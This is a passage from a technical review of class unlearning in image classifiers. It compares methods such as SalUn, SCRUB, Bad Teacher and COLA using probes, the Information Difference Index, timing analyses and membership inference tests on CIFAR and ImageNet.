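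The table also shows a weakness in the argument. The car score for trucks and ships is now 0.45, up from −0.5. An image a third of the way from the truck mean to the ship mean would score 0.40 for truck, −0.05 for ship and 0.45 for car, so the model would call it a car. The proof guarantees zero forget accuracy, but not that the retain classes keep their labels. Whether they do depends on the coefficients and on how tightly the images cluster. The problem is milder with more classes. With ten evenly spread classes and the same coefficients, the forget class scores only 0.10 at a retain mean, against 0.89 for the correct class.

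### Updating only the output layer

If realigning the output weights is enough, each method should work about as well with the encoder frozen. Gao and colleagues tested this by rerunning all seven methods while updating only the output layer. Each method kept its own approach, unlike head distillation, which used an objective designed for the purpose. In the results for one deleted class, each pair gives retain accuracy first and forget accuracy second.

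| Method | CIFAR-10, full model | CIFAR-10, output layer only | CIFAR-100, full model | CIFAR-100, output layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 94.26 / 47.67 | 93.20 / 0.00 | 74.08 / 53.20 | 73.29 / 0.00 |
| Random labelling | 92.93 / 0.00 | 93.39 / 0.00 | 72.33 / 0.00 | 73.87 / 0.20 |
| SalUn | 93.19 / 0.00 | 93.38 / 0.00 | 72.96 / 0.00 | 73.93 / 1.00 |
| SCRUB | 91.37 / 0.00 | 93.12 / 0.00 | 73.67 / 0.20 | 74.01 / 5.00 |
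| NegGrad+ | 92.85 / 0.00 | 93.08 / 0.00 | 69.90 / 0.00 | 73.28 / 0.00 |
| UNSIR | 91.84 / 0.48 | 94.48 / 0.00 | 73.77 / 3.80 | 74.64 / 0.00 |
| SVD | 92.02 / 0.00 | 93.53 / 0.01 | 71.09 / 0.00 | 73.47 / 2.60 |

On CIFAR-10, the restricted version had higher retain accuracy for six of the seven methods, and its forget accuracy was at most 0.01 points worse for any method. The seventh, fine-tuning, lost about one point of retain accuracy, but its forget accuracy fell from 47.67% to zero.

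On CIFAR-100, however, four methods forgot slightly less completely when only the output layer could change. With one deleted class, SCRUB had the highest forget accuracy of these, 5.00%, but its standard deviation of 9 points suggests that one or two of the five classes caused most of it. With ten deleted classes, restricting NegGrad+ to the output layer reduced its retain accuracy from 70.80% to 66.85%, and restricting SalUn in the same way raised its forget accuracy from 0.06% to 4.18%.

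Changing the output layer is enough to lower forget accuracy, but it isn't necessary. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) froze the output layer and the last of ResNet-18's four blocks, then trained only the earlier layers, about a quarter of the weights, with random labels. Forget accuracy still fell to between 0% and 4% in all 60 runs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The features changed, but the forget class remained about as easy to separate. On CIFAR-10, a linear probe recognised 96.8% of forget-class images, compared with 98.0% after ordinary SalUn and 91.8% after retraining.

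The same experiments cast doubt on the value of SalUn's weight selection, which distinguishes it from random labelling. When Habbati and colleagues replaced that selection with a random one of the same size, probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not measurably change. About 92% of the forget-set gradient, measured by its squared size, was already in the last two blocks and the output layer, so any choice of weights produced an update concentrated there.

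### How far the explanation holds

Real networks only approximate neural collapse. The approximation looks good for Gao and colleagues' original CIFAR-10 model, since the nearest-centre rule and the output layer were both right on 94% of test images. But *Representation Unlearning* (2026), which uses output weights as stand-ins for class means, reports that the degree of collapse varies between models and limits how well its method works without data. The proof also assumes that every image sits exactly at its class mean. Neural collapse describes training images this way, but test images scatter more widely.

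The assumption of fixed features is the more doubtful one. It fits random labelling and SalUn, which left probe accuracy nearly intact. The proof shows that gradient ascent could reach zero forget accuracy without changing the features. But NegGrad+, the tested method closest to gradient ascent, reduced probe accuracy from 94% to 67% and nearest-centre accuracy to 52%. It therefore changed the features, so misaligned weights cannot fully explain its effect.

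Even methods built on this geometry can leave a class readable. *POUR* (2025) uses neural collapse to design a projection of the features that should remove a class. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, tested one version of it on CIFAR-10 and found a forget accuracy of zero but a probe accuracy of 83.38%. The three-class example suggests how this can happen. If a projection removed the car direction from every feature, car images would land midway between trucks and ships but would still form their own cluster.

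Yong and colleagues also proved that a model can match a retrained model's output on every image and still have different features. This result is weaker than it sounds, because doubling all of a retrained model's features and halving all its output weights would also change the features without changing the outputs, and that would not preserve a deleted class. A test such as a probe is needed to show that a difference in features concerns the forget class.

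### What a probe can and cannot establish

Probe accuracies from different studies are not directly comparable. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, SCRUB scored 74.79% in Gao and colleagues' study and 46.02% in Yong and colleagues', but each score was within three points of the retrained model's in the same study. Yong and colleagues trained their probe for only ten passes through the data at a low learning rate, so it may not have found the best boundary. They also started their network from weights trained on CIFAR-100.

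Probe accuracy also depends on the type of network. Gao and colleagues did not test Bad Teacher, but *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) reports probe accuracies for it on CIFAR-10, using a vision transformer rather than a ResNet. Averaged over the ten classes, probes recognised about 97% of forget-class images after Bad Teacher, 98% after SalUn and 93% after SCRUB. SCRUB looks worse here than in the ResNet results, but pretraining may be part of the reason, since vision transformers are usually pretrained on a large image collection that already contains similar objects. When Gao and colleagues deleted three CIFAR-10 classes from a transformer pretrained on ImageNet, probe accuracy was 98.26% for SalUn and 97.35% for the retrained model, so the probe barely distinguished the two.

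A low score is not conclusive either, because a linear probe detects only what a flat boundary can separate. *Forgotten but Recognizable* (2026) compared a simple probe with a small multi-layer network trained on the same features. For three unlearning methods, including ESC, the multi-layer network recovered more of the deleted classes.

The main practical difficulty is that a probe needs labelled images of the forget class. Someone checking a deletion request may no longer have them, and although new photographs of airplanes are easy to find, new photographs of one particular person may not be. But a few images are enough. Habbati and colleagues computed the centre of a forget class from five labelled images, and the nearest-centre rule correctly classified 93.2% of the class's other images after unlearning with SalUn. An untrained network scored 25.5% on the same test.

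A probe can also partly learn the class from the labels it is trained on, as it did with Jeon and colleagues' retrained encoder, which makes its results harder to interpret. *One-Point Contraction* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by using no data from the forget set. It used a small set of other images to fit one linear map from the unlearned model's features back to the original model's features. Across 14 unlearning methods, the map restored forget accuracy to within 5% to 15% of the original. The test requires the original model, which an owner has at the time of unlearning but an outside auditor may not.

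## How much of the class each layer still holds: the Information Difference Index

A linear probe usually tests only the features at the end of the encoder, and its accuracy is hard to interpret without a retrained model for comparison. Jeon and colleagues proposed the Information Difference Index, which uses mutual information to measure how much information about the class remains across several layers. The index is scaled so that the retrained model scores 0 and the original model scores 1.

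### What a layer's features reveal about the forget class

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here the first thing is Z, the features that a given layer computes from an image. The second is a label Y, which is 1 if the image belongs to the forget class and 0 if it does not. Then

I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty (entropy) about the label before anyone looks at the features, and H(Y | Z) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards.

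Suppose airplane is the forget class and half the images in a sample are airplanes. Without the features, a guess about whether an image is an airplane has a 50% chance of being right, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The mutual information is 1 bit if the features always show whether an image is an airplane, and 0 if they don't help. If they always allow a guess with 90% certainty, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

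The maximum depends on the mix of images. When only one image in ten is an airplane, H(Y) is 0.47 bits, so no layer can hold more than that. Comparisons between models should therefore use the same mix.

### Estimating it layer by layer

Nobody can calculate this quantity directly for features with hundreds of dimensions, so Jeon and colleagues train a network to estimate it. For each layer they do the following:

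1. Freeze the model up to and including that layer.
2. Keep the architecture of the encoder's later layers but give them new random weights, and add a linear layer that turns their output into a vector f(z).
3. Create two more trainable vectors of the same length, g(1) for the forget class and g(0) for everything else.
4. Train all the new parts on images from both the forget set and the retain set.

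The training objective, called InfoNCE, scores how well an image's features match a label by the product f(z)·g(y). For a batch of K images it is

(1/K) Σ_k log [ exp(f(z_k)·g(y_k)) / ( (1/K) Σ_j exp(f(z_k)·g(y_j)) ) ].

The numerator is the score for an image paired with its own label, and the denominator is the average score for that image paired with the label of every image in the batch. If the features carry no information about the label, the estimator does best by giving both labels equal scores, so the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0. If the features determine the label completely, the image's own label gets a very high score and the other label gets almost none. Half the labels in the half-airplane sample match the image's own, so the denominator is about half the numerator. The fraction is then about 2, and its base-2 logarithm is about 1 bit, which is all the information in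 an evenly split binary label.

Training maximizes this value, and the highest value reached is the estimate. A poorly trained estimator gives an estimate that is too low.

The estimator reuses the layers that follow the one being measured, so it has more layers to process early features than late ones. Early features are close to raw pixels, and detecting an airplane from them takes many further layers. At the end of the encoder, only the added linear layer remains, so the estimator is essentially a linear probe that separates the forget class from all the others.

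### The index

Write I_ℓ for the estimate at layer ℓ. The index compares the unlearned model's excess over the retrained model with the original model's excess:

index = Σ_ℓ [ I_ℓ(unlearned) − I_ℓ(retrained) ] / Σ_ℓ [ I_ℓ(original) − I_ℓ(retrained) ].

If a layer's estimates are 0.60 for the original model, 0.40 for the retrained model and 0.58 for the unlearned model, the index is (0.58 − 0.40) / (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.18 / 0.20 = 0.9. Nine-tenths of the original model's excess over the retrained model remains. If unlearning had lowered the estimate to 0.36, the index would be −0.2. Jeon and colleagues call a negative value over-unlearning, because the features then carry less information about the class than those of a model trained without it. The formula also allows values above 1.

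In practice, Jeon and colleagues sum over only the last two blocks of ResNet-18, and the last three blocks of ResNet-50 or a vision transformer, because the original and retrained models barely differ in their early layers.

### Similar accuracies, very different indices

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, every method in the table below had a forget accuracy of 0.10% or less, but their index values differ widely. The version published in March 2026 gives the same values as the October 2024 version.

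| Method | CIFAR-10, index | ImageNet-1K, forget accuracy (%) | ImageNet-1K, index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Teacher | 1.014 | 1.99 | 1.152 |
| SalUn | 0.936 | 10.33 | 0.343 |
| Random labelling | 0.830 | 0.04 | 1.002 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.671 | 0.00 | 0.102 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.334 | 0.00 | 0.328 |
| ℓ1-sparse | 0.293 | 2.43 | 0.239 |
| SCRUB | −0.056 | 0.72 | 0.517 |

(The gradient ascent here is the NegGrad+ variant.)

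On CIFAR-10, SalUn and Bad Teacher score close to head distillation, which scores exactly 1 because it keeps the original encoder. SCRUB scores close to the retrained model. The 2% test and the linear probes that Gao and colleagues ran independently also place SalUn near the original model and SCRUB near the retrained one.

Bad Teacher's training objective plausibly explains how it could score above 1, which means that unlearning made the forget class easier to pick out. To copy an untrained teacher on forget-set images and a competent teacher on everything else, the student has to tell the two groups apart, and the estimator tests that distinction. Random labelling and SalUn create a similar incentive because they also require different behaviour on the forget class.

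The order changes on ImageNet-1K (five classes, ResNet-50). SCRUB rises to 0.517 and SalUn falls to 0.343, while random labelling is at 1.002. Forget accuracy and the index rank these three methods in opposite orders. Random labelling brings forget accuracy almost to zero but keeps all of the original excess. SalUn still labels a tenth of the forget images correctly but removes about two-thirds of the excess.

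SalUn is a form of random labelling, so the gap between the two may come partly from different amounts of training. SalUn ran for five passes through the data and random labelling for three, and SalUn took about four times as long. Jeon and colleagues also chose the number of passes and the learning rate for each baseline by its forget and test accuracy, without considering whether it removed anything from the encoder. The index therefore describes only one tuned version of each method.

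Results for other networks and larger deletions are no more stable:

| Setting | SalUn | SCRUB | Bad Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one class, ResNet-50 | 0.832 | 0.067 | 1.153 |
| CIFAR-10, one class, vision transformer | 1.066 | 0.907 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10, two classes, ResNet-18 | 0.951 | 0.374 | 1.010 |
| CIFAR-100, one class, ResNet-18 | 0.529 | 0.339 | 1.079 |
| CIFAR-100, one class, ResNet-50 | 0.679 | 0.620 | 0.990 |
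| CIFAR-100, twenty classes, ResNet-18 | 1.113 | 0.997 | 1.211 |
| ImageNet-1K, five classes, vision transformer | 0.980 | −0.846 | 1.312 |

Only Bad Teacher is consistent, retaining about as much information about the class as the original model, or more, in every setting. SCRUB's index ranges from −0.846 to 0.997, so its good result on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 is weak evidence of how it will perform in other settings.

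### Can a method bring the index down?

Jeon and colleagues' method COLA ("collapse and align") shows that the index can fall toward zero while the network keeps its accuracy. COLA first trains the encoder on the retain set alone, pulling images of the same class close together in feature space. As these clusters tighten, they absorb the forget-class images, which no longer have a cluster of their own. COLA then attaches a new output layer and trains the whole network on the retain set as usual.

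The index can fall close to zero while the model remains useful. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, COLA's index was 0.010 and its forget accuracy was zero, while its test accuracy was 95.36%, compared with 95.64% for the retrained model. Across all eleven class-deletion settings that Jeon and colleagues tried, COLA's index stayed between −0.067 and 0.044.

COLA may not do this reliably. In *Erase at the Core*, Lee, Kim and Kim (2026) applied the same index to ResNet-50 after deleting 100 random classes from ImageNet-1K, and COLA scored 0.867. On CIFAR-100, with ten classes deleted, it scored 0.744. Their own method scored 0.051 and 0.291 in the same two tests. Each team's method did best in that team's own tests, perhaps because each team knows best how to tune its own method. The larger deletions may also be harder, though Jeon and colleagues reported 0.007 for COLA after deleting twenty CIFAR-100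 classes from a smaller network.

In a second set of ratings from the same experiments, SalUn scored 0.873 and SCRUB 0.577 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-1K, SalUn scored 0.421 and SCRUB 0.702, and the lower score again makes SalUn look better on the larger dataset. But SalUn's retain accuracy there fell from 80.01% before unlearning to 39.84% after. Jeon and colleagues warn against using the index alone because a low value can mean that the network has lost information about everything.

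Lee and colleagues also report only the absolute value of the index. A table lists one of their variants as 0.233, but its actual value was −0.233. SalUn's 0.421 could therefore mean that the network kept much of the information about the class, or that it was damaged and held less than the retrained network, and these failures need different remedies.

### The estimate depends on the estimator

Calling the measured quantity mutual information is a problem in theory. A network almost never maps two different photographs to exactly the same features, so in principle the features identify the photograph, and the photograph determines whether it shows an airplane. The true mutual information would therefore be close to its maximum for the original model, the retrained model and even a network with random weights. The procedure instead measures how much information a particular estimator can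 extract with limited training. This is arguably more useful, because an attacker faces similar limits, but the result depends on the estimator's design and settings.

Jeon and colleagues varied those settings, training the estimator with a learning rate ten times higher for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 than for a vision transformer on ImageNet-1K. Each model also needs its own estimator, so if one estimator trains less well than another, the difference shows up in the index as if it were forgetting.

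There is some evidence that this isn't a serious problem for rankings. Over five runs on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the standard deviation was 0.012 for SalUn and 0.008 for SCRUB. The ranking of six methods on CIFAR-100 also stayed the same at forget-to-retain image ratios of 1:5, 1:20 and 1:99. However, small variation between runs does not rule out an error common to all of them.

A network with random weights is a good test, since it has learned nothing about any class. It scored −1.281 on CIFAR-10 and −2.955 on CIFAR-100. Jeon and colleagues compared this with a membership inference attack based on the network's internal activations, which on CIFAR-100 flagged about 53% of forget-set images for the original, the retrained and the random model alike. The index is clearly better at recognising the untrained network. (That it separates the original from the retrained model is no achievement,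 because the formula fixes those two values at 1 and 0.)

An index of 0 means that the features hold as much information about the forget class as a retrained model's do, which can be a lot. On CIFAR-10, the retrained model scores 1.281 units above the random network, and the original model scores 1 unit above the retrained one. So about 56% of the original model's gain over the random network (1.281 out of 2.281) is also present in a model that never saw the class. On CIFAR-100, the share is about 75%.

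The index also measures a difference between two quantities that may be similar, and it becomes erratic when that difference is small. This probably explains some of the extreme values for pretrained transformers, whose features already separate many classes. Plain fine-tuning, which never uses the forget set, scored −0.871 on CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer. With another pretrained transformer, Lee and colleagues recorded a magnitude of 6.132 for a network whose retain accuracy had fallen to 0.11%, equivalent to random guessing among the 900 remaining classes.

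### Doing without the retrained model

Computing the index for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 takes under five minutes, but it requires a retrained model, which took 171 minutes to produce in that setting. Anyone who has a retrained model could deploy it instead of the unlearned one.

Jeon and colleagues suggest using some other reasonable model as the reference. Suppose this substitute would itself score r on the ordinary index. It follows from the formula that every other score changes to

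new index = (old index − r) / (1 − r).

As long as r is below 1, this keeps all the methods in the same order, but it moves the zero point, which gave the index its meaning. On CIFAR-100, Jeon and colleagues tried a fine-tuned model as the reference. Working back from their figures, its own index was about 0.25, so it still held about a quarter of the excess information. Measured against it, SCRUB fell from 0.339 to 0.121, SalUn from 0.529 to 0.373, and COLA from −0.038 to −0.381. A perfectly retrained model would have scored about −0.33 and looked over-unlearned.

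An owner without a retrained model cannot determine r. The substitute can show which of two methods left less of the class in the encoder, but not whether either left an acceptable amount.

### When layers cancel out

The index adds up signed differences, so a layer with too much information can offset a layer with too little. Here is an invented example with two blocks:

| Model | Earlier block | Later block |
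|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Retrained | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Unlearned | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The unlearned model is 0.10 above the retrained one in the earlier block and 0.10 below it in the later block. These differences cancel, so the index is zero. Yet the earlier block still has five-sixths of its original excess, and anyone with the weights could replace the later block with a new one trained on the earlier block's output.

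SCRUB's −0.056 on CIFAR-10 probably does not result from positive and negative layer differences cancelling out, because Jeon and colleagues also plotted the estimates block by block, and SCRUB's curve ran close to the retrained model's. But a single index per method is not enough to rule out cancellation. Publishing the value for each layer would solve the problem without extra computation, since the index already requires those values. Adding up absolute differences would also prevent cancellation, but the index would then no longer distinguish leftover information from over-unlearning.

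## Short unlearning times and the layers left untouched

Researchers usually count a shorter unlearning run as a better result. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues, 2026) counts unlearning as successful only if it takes far less time than retraining and produces a model that closely resembles the retrained one. Unlearning time tests only the first condition, and a method can shorten it by changing less of the network. Head distillation, the extreme case, finished in 6.2 seconds because it left the whole encoder unchanged.

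### EU-k and CF-k

Two simple methods let researchers choose how much of the network to change. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, introduced both as baselines for comparison:

- EU-k ("exact unlearning") gives the last k layers new random weights and trains them from scratch on the retain set.
- CF-k ("catastrophic forgetting") keeps the current weights of the last k layers and continues training them on the retain set.

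Both freeze every earlier layer. This saves time because training has a forward pass, which computes the network's output, and a backward pass, which computes how to change each weight. The backward pass starts at the output and can stop when it reaches the frozen layers. As a rule of thumb, a full backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. If the trainable layers account for a quarter of the computation, training on a batch of images takes 1 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.5 times the computation of a forward pass, instead of 3 times.

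Goel and colleagues chose to freeze the early layers because these mostly capture generic, low-level patterns, while later layers hold more of what is specific to the dataset. The early layers also take the most computation. Freezing them should therefore save a lot of time and preserve relatively little about the forget class.

But any information the frozen layers hold about the forgotten class remains intact, as it does in head distillation, and the retrained layers still receive it as input. The "exact" in EU-k applies only to the last k layers.

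Goel and colleagues found that deleting a class was a poor way to detect these leftovers. On CIFAR-10, an error-based test could not distinguish a 110-layer network with only its last layer retrained from a fully retrained one. For a harder test, they swapped the labels of some cat and dog images, trained a network on them and asked each method to remove the mislabelled images. Retraining only the last layer left much of the confusion in place, and retraining more layers removed more of it. This experiment deleted mislabelled images rather than a class, but it shows that information can survive below the retrained layers when the usual class-deletion test detects nothing.

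### Time and removal side by side

Jeon and colleagues ran both methods with k set to 5 and 10. The table shows the unlearning times and the Information Difference Index, which is 0 for the retrained model and 1 for the original.

| Model | CIFAR-10, minutes | CIFAR-10, index | CIFAR-10, test accuracy (%) | ImageNet-1K, minutes | ImageNet-1K, index | ImageNet-1K, test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
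| Retrained | 154.56 | 0 | 95.64 | 2,661.90 | 0 | 75.88 |
| EU-5 | 1.54 | 0.528 | 95.25 | 193.38 | 0.183 | 71.22 |
| CF-5 | 1.57 | 0.675 | 95.54 | 81.53 | 0.701 | 74.16 |
| EU-10 | 2.42 | −0.349 | 93.61 | 193.79 | −0.051 | 65.78 |
| CF-10 | 2.31 | −0.060 | 94.95 | 82.29 | 0.608 | 72.34 |

On CIFAR-10, EU-5 kept about half of the original model's excess information about the class, despite excellent results on the three usual metrics. It was 100 times faster than retraining, with a forget accuracy of zero and a retain accuracy of 100%. If the 5 in EU-5 counts layers in the usual way, the last five layers of ResNet-18 contain about three-quarters of its weights, so EU-5 kept this information even after retraining most of the network from scratch.

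Updating ten layers took less than a minute longer. For CF-k, the extra 44 seconds reduced the index from 0.675 to −0.060, while test accuracy fell by 0.59 points. A fast method can therefore still remove the class information, but choosing the faster version on time alone would have left two-thirds of the excess in place. EU-10 removed too much. Its features held less information about the class than the retrained model's, and its test accuracy was two points lower.

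The ImageNet-1K results are less encouraging. CF-5 was the fastest of the 12 approximate methods in the main comparison and had a forget accuracy of zero. Its membership inference attack rate was 10.21%, close to the retrained model's 9.41%. Only the index, at 0.701, suggested that much of the class remained, and raising k from five to ten lowered it only to 0.608. Ten layers are more than half of ResNet-18 but only a fifth of the ResNet-50 used here, so a value of k that works for one network may be too small for another.

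The number of frozen layers cannot be the whole explanation, because EU-10 froze the same layers as CF-10 and its index was −0.051. EU-10 started its trainable layers from random weights and ran for five passes through the data, while CF-10 started from the old weights and ran for two. But EU-10 also lost ten points of test accuracy, so its low index may partly reflect general damage to the model.

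A slow method is not necessarily thorough either. On ImageNet-1K, SalUn took 794 minutes, longer than any other approximate method, and scored 0.343 on the index, while fine-tuning the whole network took 140 minutes and scored 0.102. Across the 12 approximate methods, the rank correlation between time and index is 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and 0.09 on ImageNet-1K, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. With so few methods, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

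### Where the saving comes from

Jeon and colleagues also report how many passes through the data each method made, so readers can separate the effect of freezing layers from the effect of training for less time.

| Dataset and method | Passes | Total minutes | Time per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, retraining | 300 | 154.56 | 30.9 seconds |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuning all layers | 25 | 6.44 | 15.5 seconds |
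| CIFAR-10, EU-10 | 14 | 2.42 | 10.4 seconds |
| CIFAR-10, EU-5 | 14 | 1.54 | 6.6 seconds |
| ImageNet-1K, retraining | 90 | 2,661.90 | 29.6 minutes |
| ImageNet-1K, fine-tuning all layers | 3 | 140.04 | 46.7 minutes |
| ImageNet-1K, CF-5 | 2 | 81.53 | 40.8 minutes |

Most of the saving in time comes from making fewer passes. Compared with fine-tuning every layer, freezing all but the last five (CF-5) reduced the time per pass by 57% on CIFAR-10 but by only 13% on ImageNet-1K. CF-5 was the fastest method on ImageNet-1K mainly because it stopped after two passes.

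The table also shows that a speed-up can be unreliable. Retraining and full fine-tuning both update every layer using the same images, so a pass should take about as long with either method. Yet a retraining pass took twice as long as a fine-tuning pass on CIFAR-10 and about a third less time on ImageNet-1K. Differences in batch size or the number of graphics processors (GPUs) could explain this. If retraining on CIFAR-10 had run at the pace of fine-tuning, it would have taken 77 minutes, and EU-5 would have been 50 times faster than retraining instead of 100 times. Jeon and colleagues caution that wall-clock time varies greatly with the computing environment.

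Unlearning times are even harder to compare across studies. The table gives each method's time as a percentage of retraining time on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. Li and colleagues deleted 1,000 images from one class and used the settings from each method's original paper, while Jeon and colleagues deleted a whole class and searched for their own settings.

| Method | Li and colleagues | Jeon and colleagues |
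|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 8% | 2.3% |
| SCRUB | 3% | 2.3% |
| Bad Teacher | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Bad Teacher is the fastest of the three in one study and the slowest in the other.

### Costs outside the reported time

A reported unlearning time normally covers one successful run and leaves out any preparation during the original training. Li and colleagues tested a method called Amnesiac unlearning, which saves nearly every weight update during training so that it can later reverse the updates involving deleted data. Unlearning took 39% as long as retraining, but the saved updates filled 428 gigabytes.

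The larger omission is usually the time spent on tuning. Unlearning methods are sensitive to settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes, and finding good values takes many runs. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) is unusually open about this. It compared 18 methods at deleting a random 10% of the training data, and tried 300 combinations of settings for each method, dataset and network before the ten runs it evaluated. Its efficiency score divides the time for retraining by the time for one run of the method, so it excludes those 300 trials. If a method is 20 times faster than retraining, 300 trials take as long as 15 retrainings.

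Even a modest search can use up the whole saving. Take a hypothetical owner who tries 30 settings at five minutes each:

30 × 5 minutes = 150 minutes.

The search takes about as long as Jeon and colleagues took to retrain ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (154.56 minutes), but the owner would report an unlearning time of five minutes.

The owner might need to tune only once. If the same settings worked for ten deletion requests, each request would take an average of 15 minutes of tuning and five minutes of unlearning, still far less than retraining. It is uncertain whether the same settings would work across requests. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes a separate search for each unlearning setting and acknowledges that adapting to the data in each request might be difficult in practice.

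Some searches also need a retrained model. Cadet and colleagues scored each trial partly by how closely its accuracies matched those of a model retrained without the deleted data. This is a sensible way for researchers to give every method a fair chance, but an owner who did the same would have to retrain the model before unlearning began. In *SUPREME*, a software framework for comparing unlearning methods, Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues (2026) note that retraining takes up most of the total running time when there are many classes to delete or many repeated runs. They deleted five people from a face-recognition dataset, one at a time, and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds, which required 50 retrained models for each type of network.

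Unlearning methods can be tuned without a retrained model. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) reports choosing settings for every method by one rule that does not use retraining, though its running times still cover single runs. Class deletion makes this easier, because the owner already knows that the retrained model's forget accuracy would be zero. But a search based only on forget accuracy, retain accuracy and time tends to favour the shortest run that reaches zero. Gao and colleagues' random-labelling experiment showed that such a run can leave the class intact in the features.

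Adding a removal test to the search would correct that bias but slow the search down. Jeon and colleagues needed 40 to 50 minutes to compute the index for one ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, or perhaps three to four minutes if they measured only the later layers and used fewer images. Even at three minutes per model, testing 30 trial settings would add 90 minutes.

### Comparing times at the same level of removal

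Comparing unlearning times is more informative when the methods have achieved the same result. *Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that briefly trains a second model on the retain set and uses its outputs to guide the unlearned one. The amount of training the second model gets is adjustable, and more training makes the result more like a retrained model but takes longer. If these settings were ranked by time alone, the one with the least training would always come first.

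A fairer comparison would fix a required level of removal and a minimum accuracy, then measure how long each method takes to reach both. For example, the requirement could be an index within 0.1 of zero and test accuracy within one point of the retrained model's. Of the 12 approximate methods that Jeon and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10, three meet it: CF-10 in 2.31 minutes, SCRUB in 3.49 and COLA, their own method, in 4.91. The two fastest methods, EU-5 and CF-5, do not.

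On ImageNet-1K, only COLA meets the requirement, and it takes 171 minutes. Fine-tuning took 140 minutes and missed the limit on the index by 0.002, much less than the score's standard deviation of 0.026. Results near the limit therefore need repeated runs, and researchers should choose the limit before they see the scores. The times come from finished runs with settings chosen for accuracy, so they do not show how soon each method could have met the requirement, or whether a method that failed would have passed with more training.

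The comparison should also use the same hardware and, as Goel and colleagues recommend, the same original model, because some models are easier to unlearn from than others. Each method should get the same amount of tuning. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025), for example, reports the tuning of its language models by listing the number of trials and the approximate duration of each search, such as 500 trials in seven hours on one GPU for a Llama model. It also gives every method the same total number of forward and backward passes, so each run uses roughly the same computation.

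## How a retrained model mislabels the deleted class: the class membership test

Probes and the Information Difference Index examine a network's features, so they need access to its inner layers. A deleted class can also leave evidence in the outputs. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained without automobiles must still give every photograph of an automobile one of its nine labels. Images of a deleted class tend to get the label of a similar class. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, retrained ResNet-18 without automobiles and found that it classified most automobiles as trucks. For handwritten digits, the class nearest to a deleted 8 was 3, and on CIFAR-100 the class nearest to a deleted beaver was the shrew.

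Forget accuracy misses this pattern because it counts all wrong labels alike, but anyone who knows what the retrained model would do can check for it with a set of car photographs. *Delete and Retain* (2025) asks the same counterfactual question about document classification, namely which class a document would have fallen into if its own class had never existed.

### Membership inference in unlearning studies

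The usual tool for finding training data in a model's outputs is the membership inference attack. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and Sundaram (2025), in *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning*, describe the version that many unlearning studies use:

1. Record the model's confidence in the correct class for training images from the retain set ("members") and for test images of the same classes ("non-members").
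2. Train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart by that confidence.
3. Apply the classifier to the forget set and report the share of images it calls non-members.

*Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning* (2025) calls this share "MIA-efficacy" and treats a higher value as a sign of more complete removal. *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* instead reports the share classified as members, so a low value is good in that paper. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) reports an efficacy of 0.99 for its own method on CIFAR-100 and concludes that the method effectively removes the information about the forget set.

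That conclusion does not follow when the forget set is a whole class. The attack uses confidence in the correct class, which for these images is the forget class itself. Once a model gives that class almost no probability, every forget-set image looks like a non-member. A masked model should therefore score about 100%, as the retrained model does, so the attack largely repeats what forget accuracy already measures. (Attacks based on entropy use the whole output, but head distillation did well on one of those too.)

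An attack can also fail because it is weak. Goel and colleagues warned that the result depends heavily on an attack classifier that may be unreliable. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) makes this point more precise with a game. The attacker receives an unlearned model and one example, and has to say whether the model unlearned that example or never trained on it. If unlearned and retrained models had identical distributions, even the best attacker would be right only 50% of the time.

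Most unlearning studies use one decision rule for all examples. Hayes and colleagues introduced U-LiRA, an attack that uses a separate rule for each example. The attacker produces many models that unlearned the example and many that never trained on it, then determines which group better matches the tested model's output on that example. U-LiRA showed that the weaker, single-rule attacks had overstated the privacy that unlearning provides. It also showed that two unlearning methods, one of them SCRUB, increased leakage for more than half of the retained training examples. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* later introduced RULI, another per-example attack, and reports even higher success rates.

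### Why an attack on single images fits a deleted class poorly

When a few scattered photographs are deleted, the natural comparison is between them and similar photographs that the model never trained on. That comparison doesn't suit a deleted class, because the retrained model has trained on no images of the class. The test should check whether the unlearned model ever trained on the class, rather than whether it retains information about particular images.

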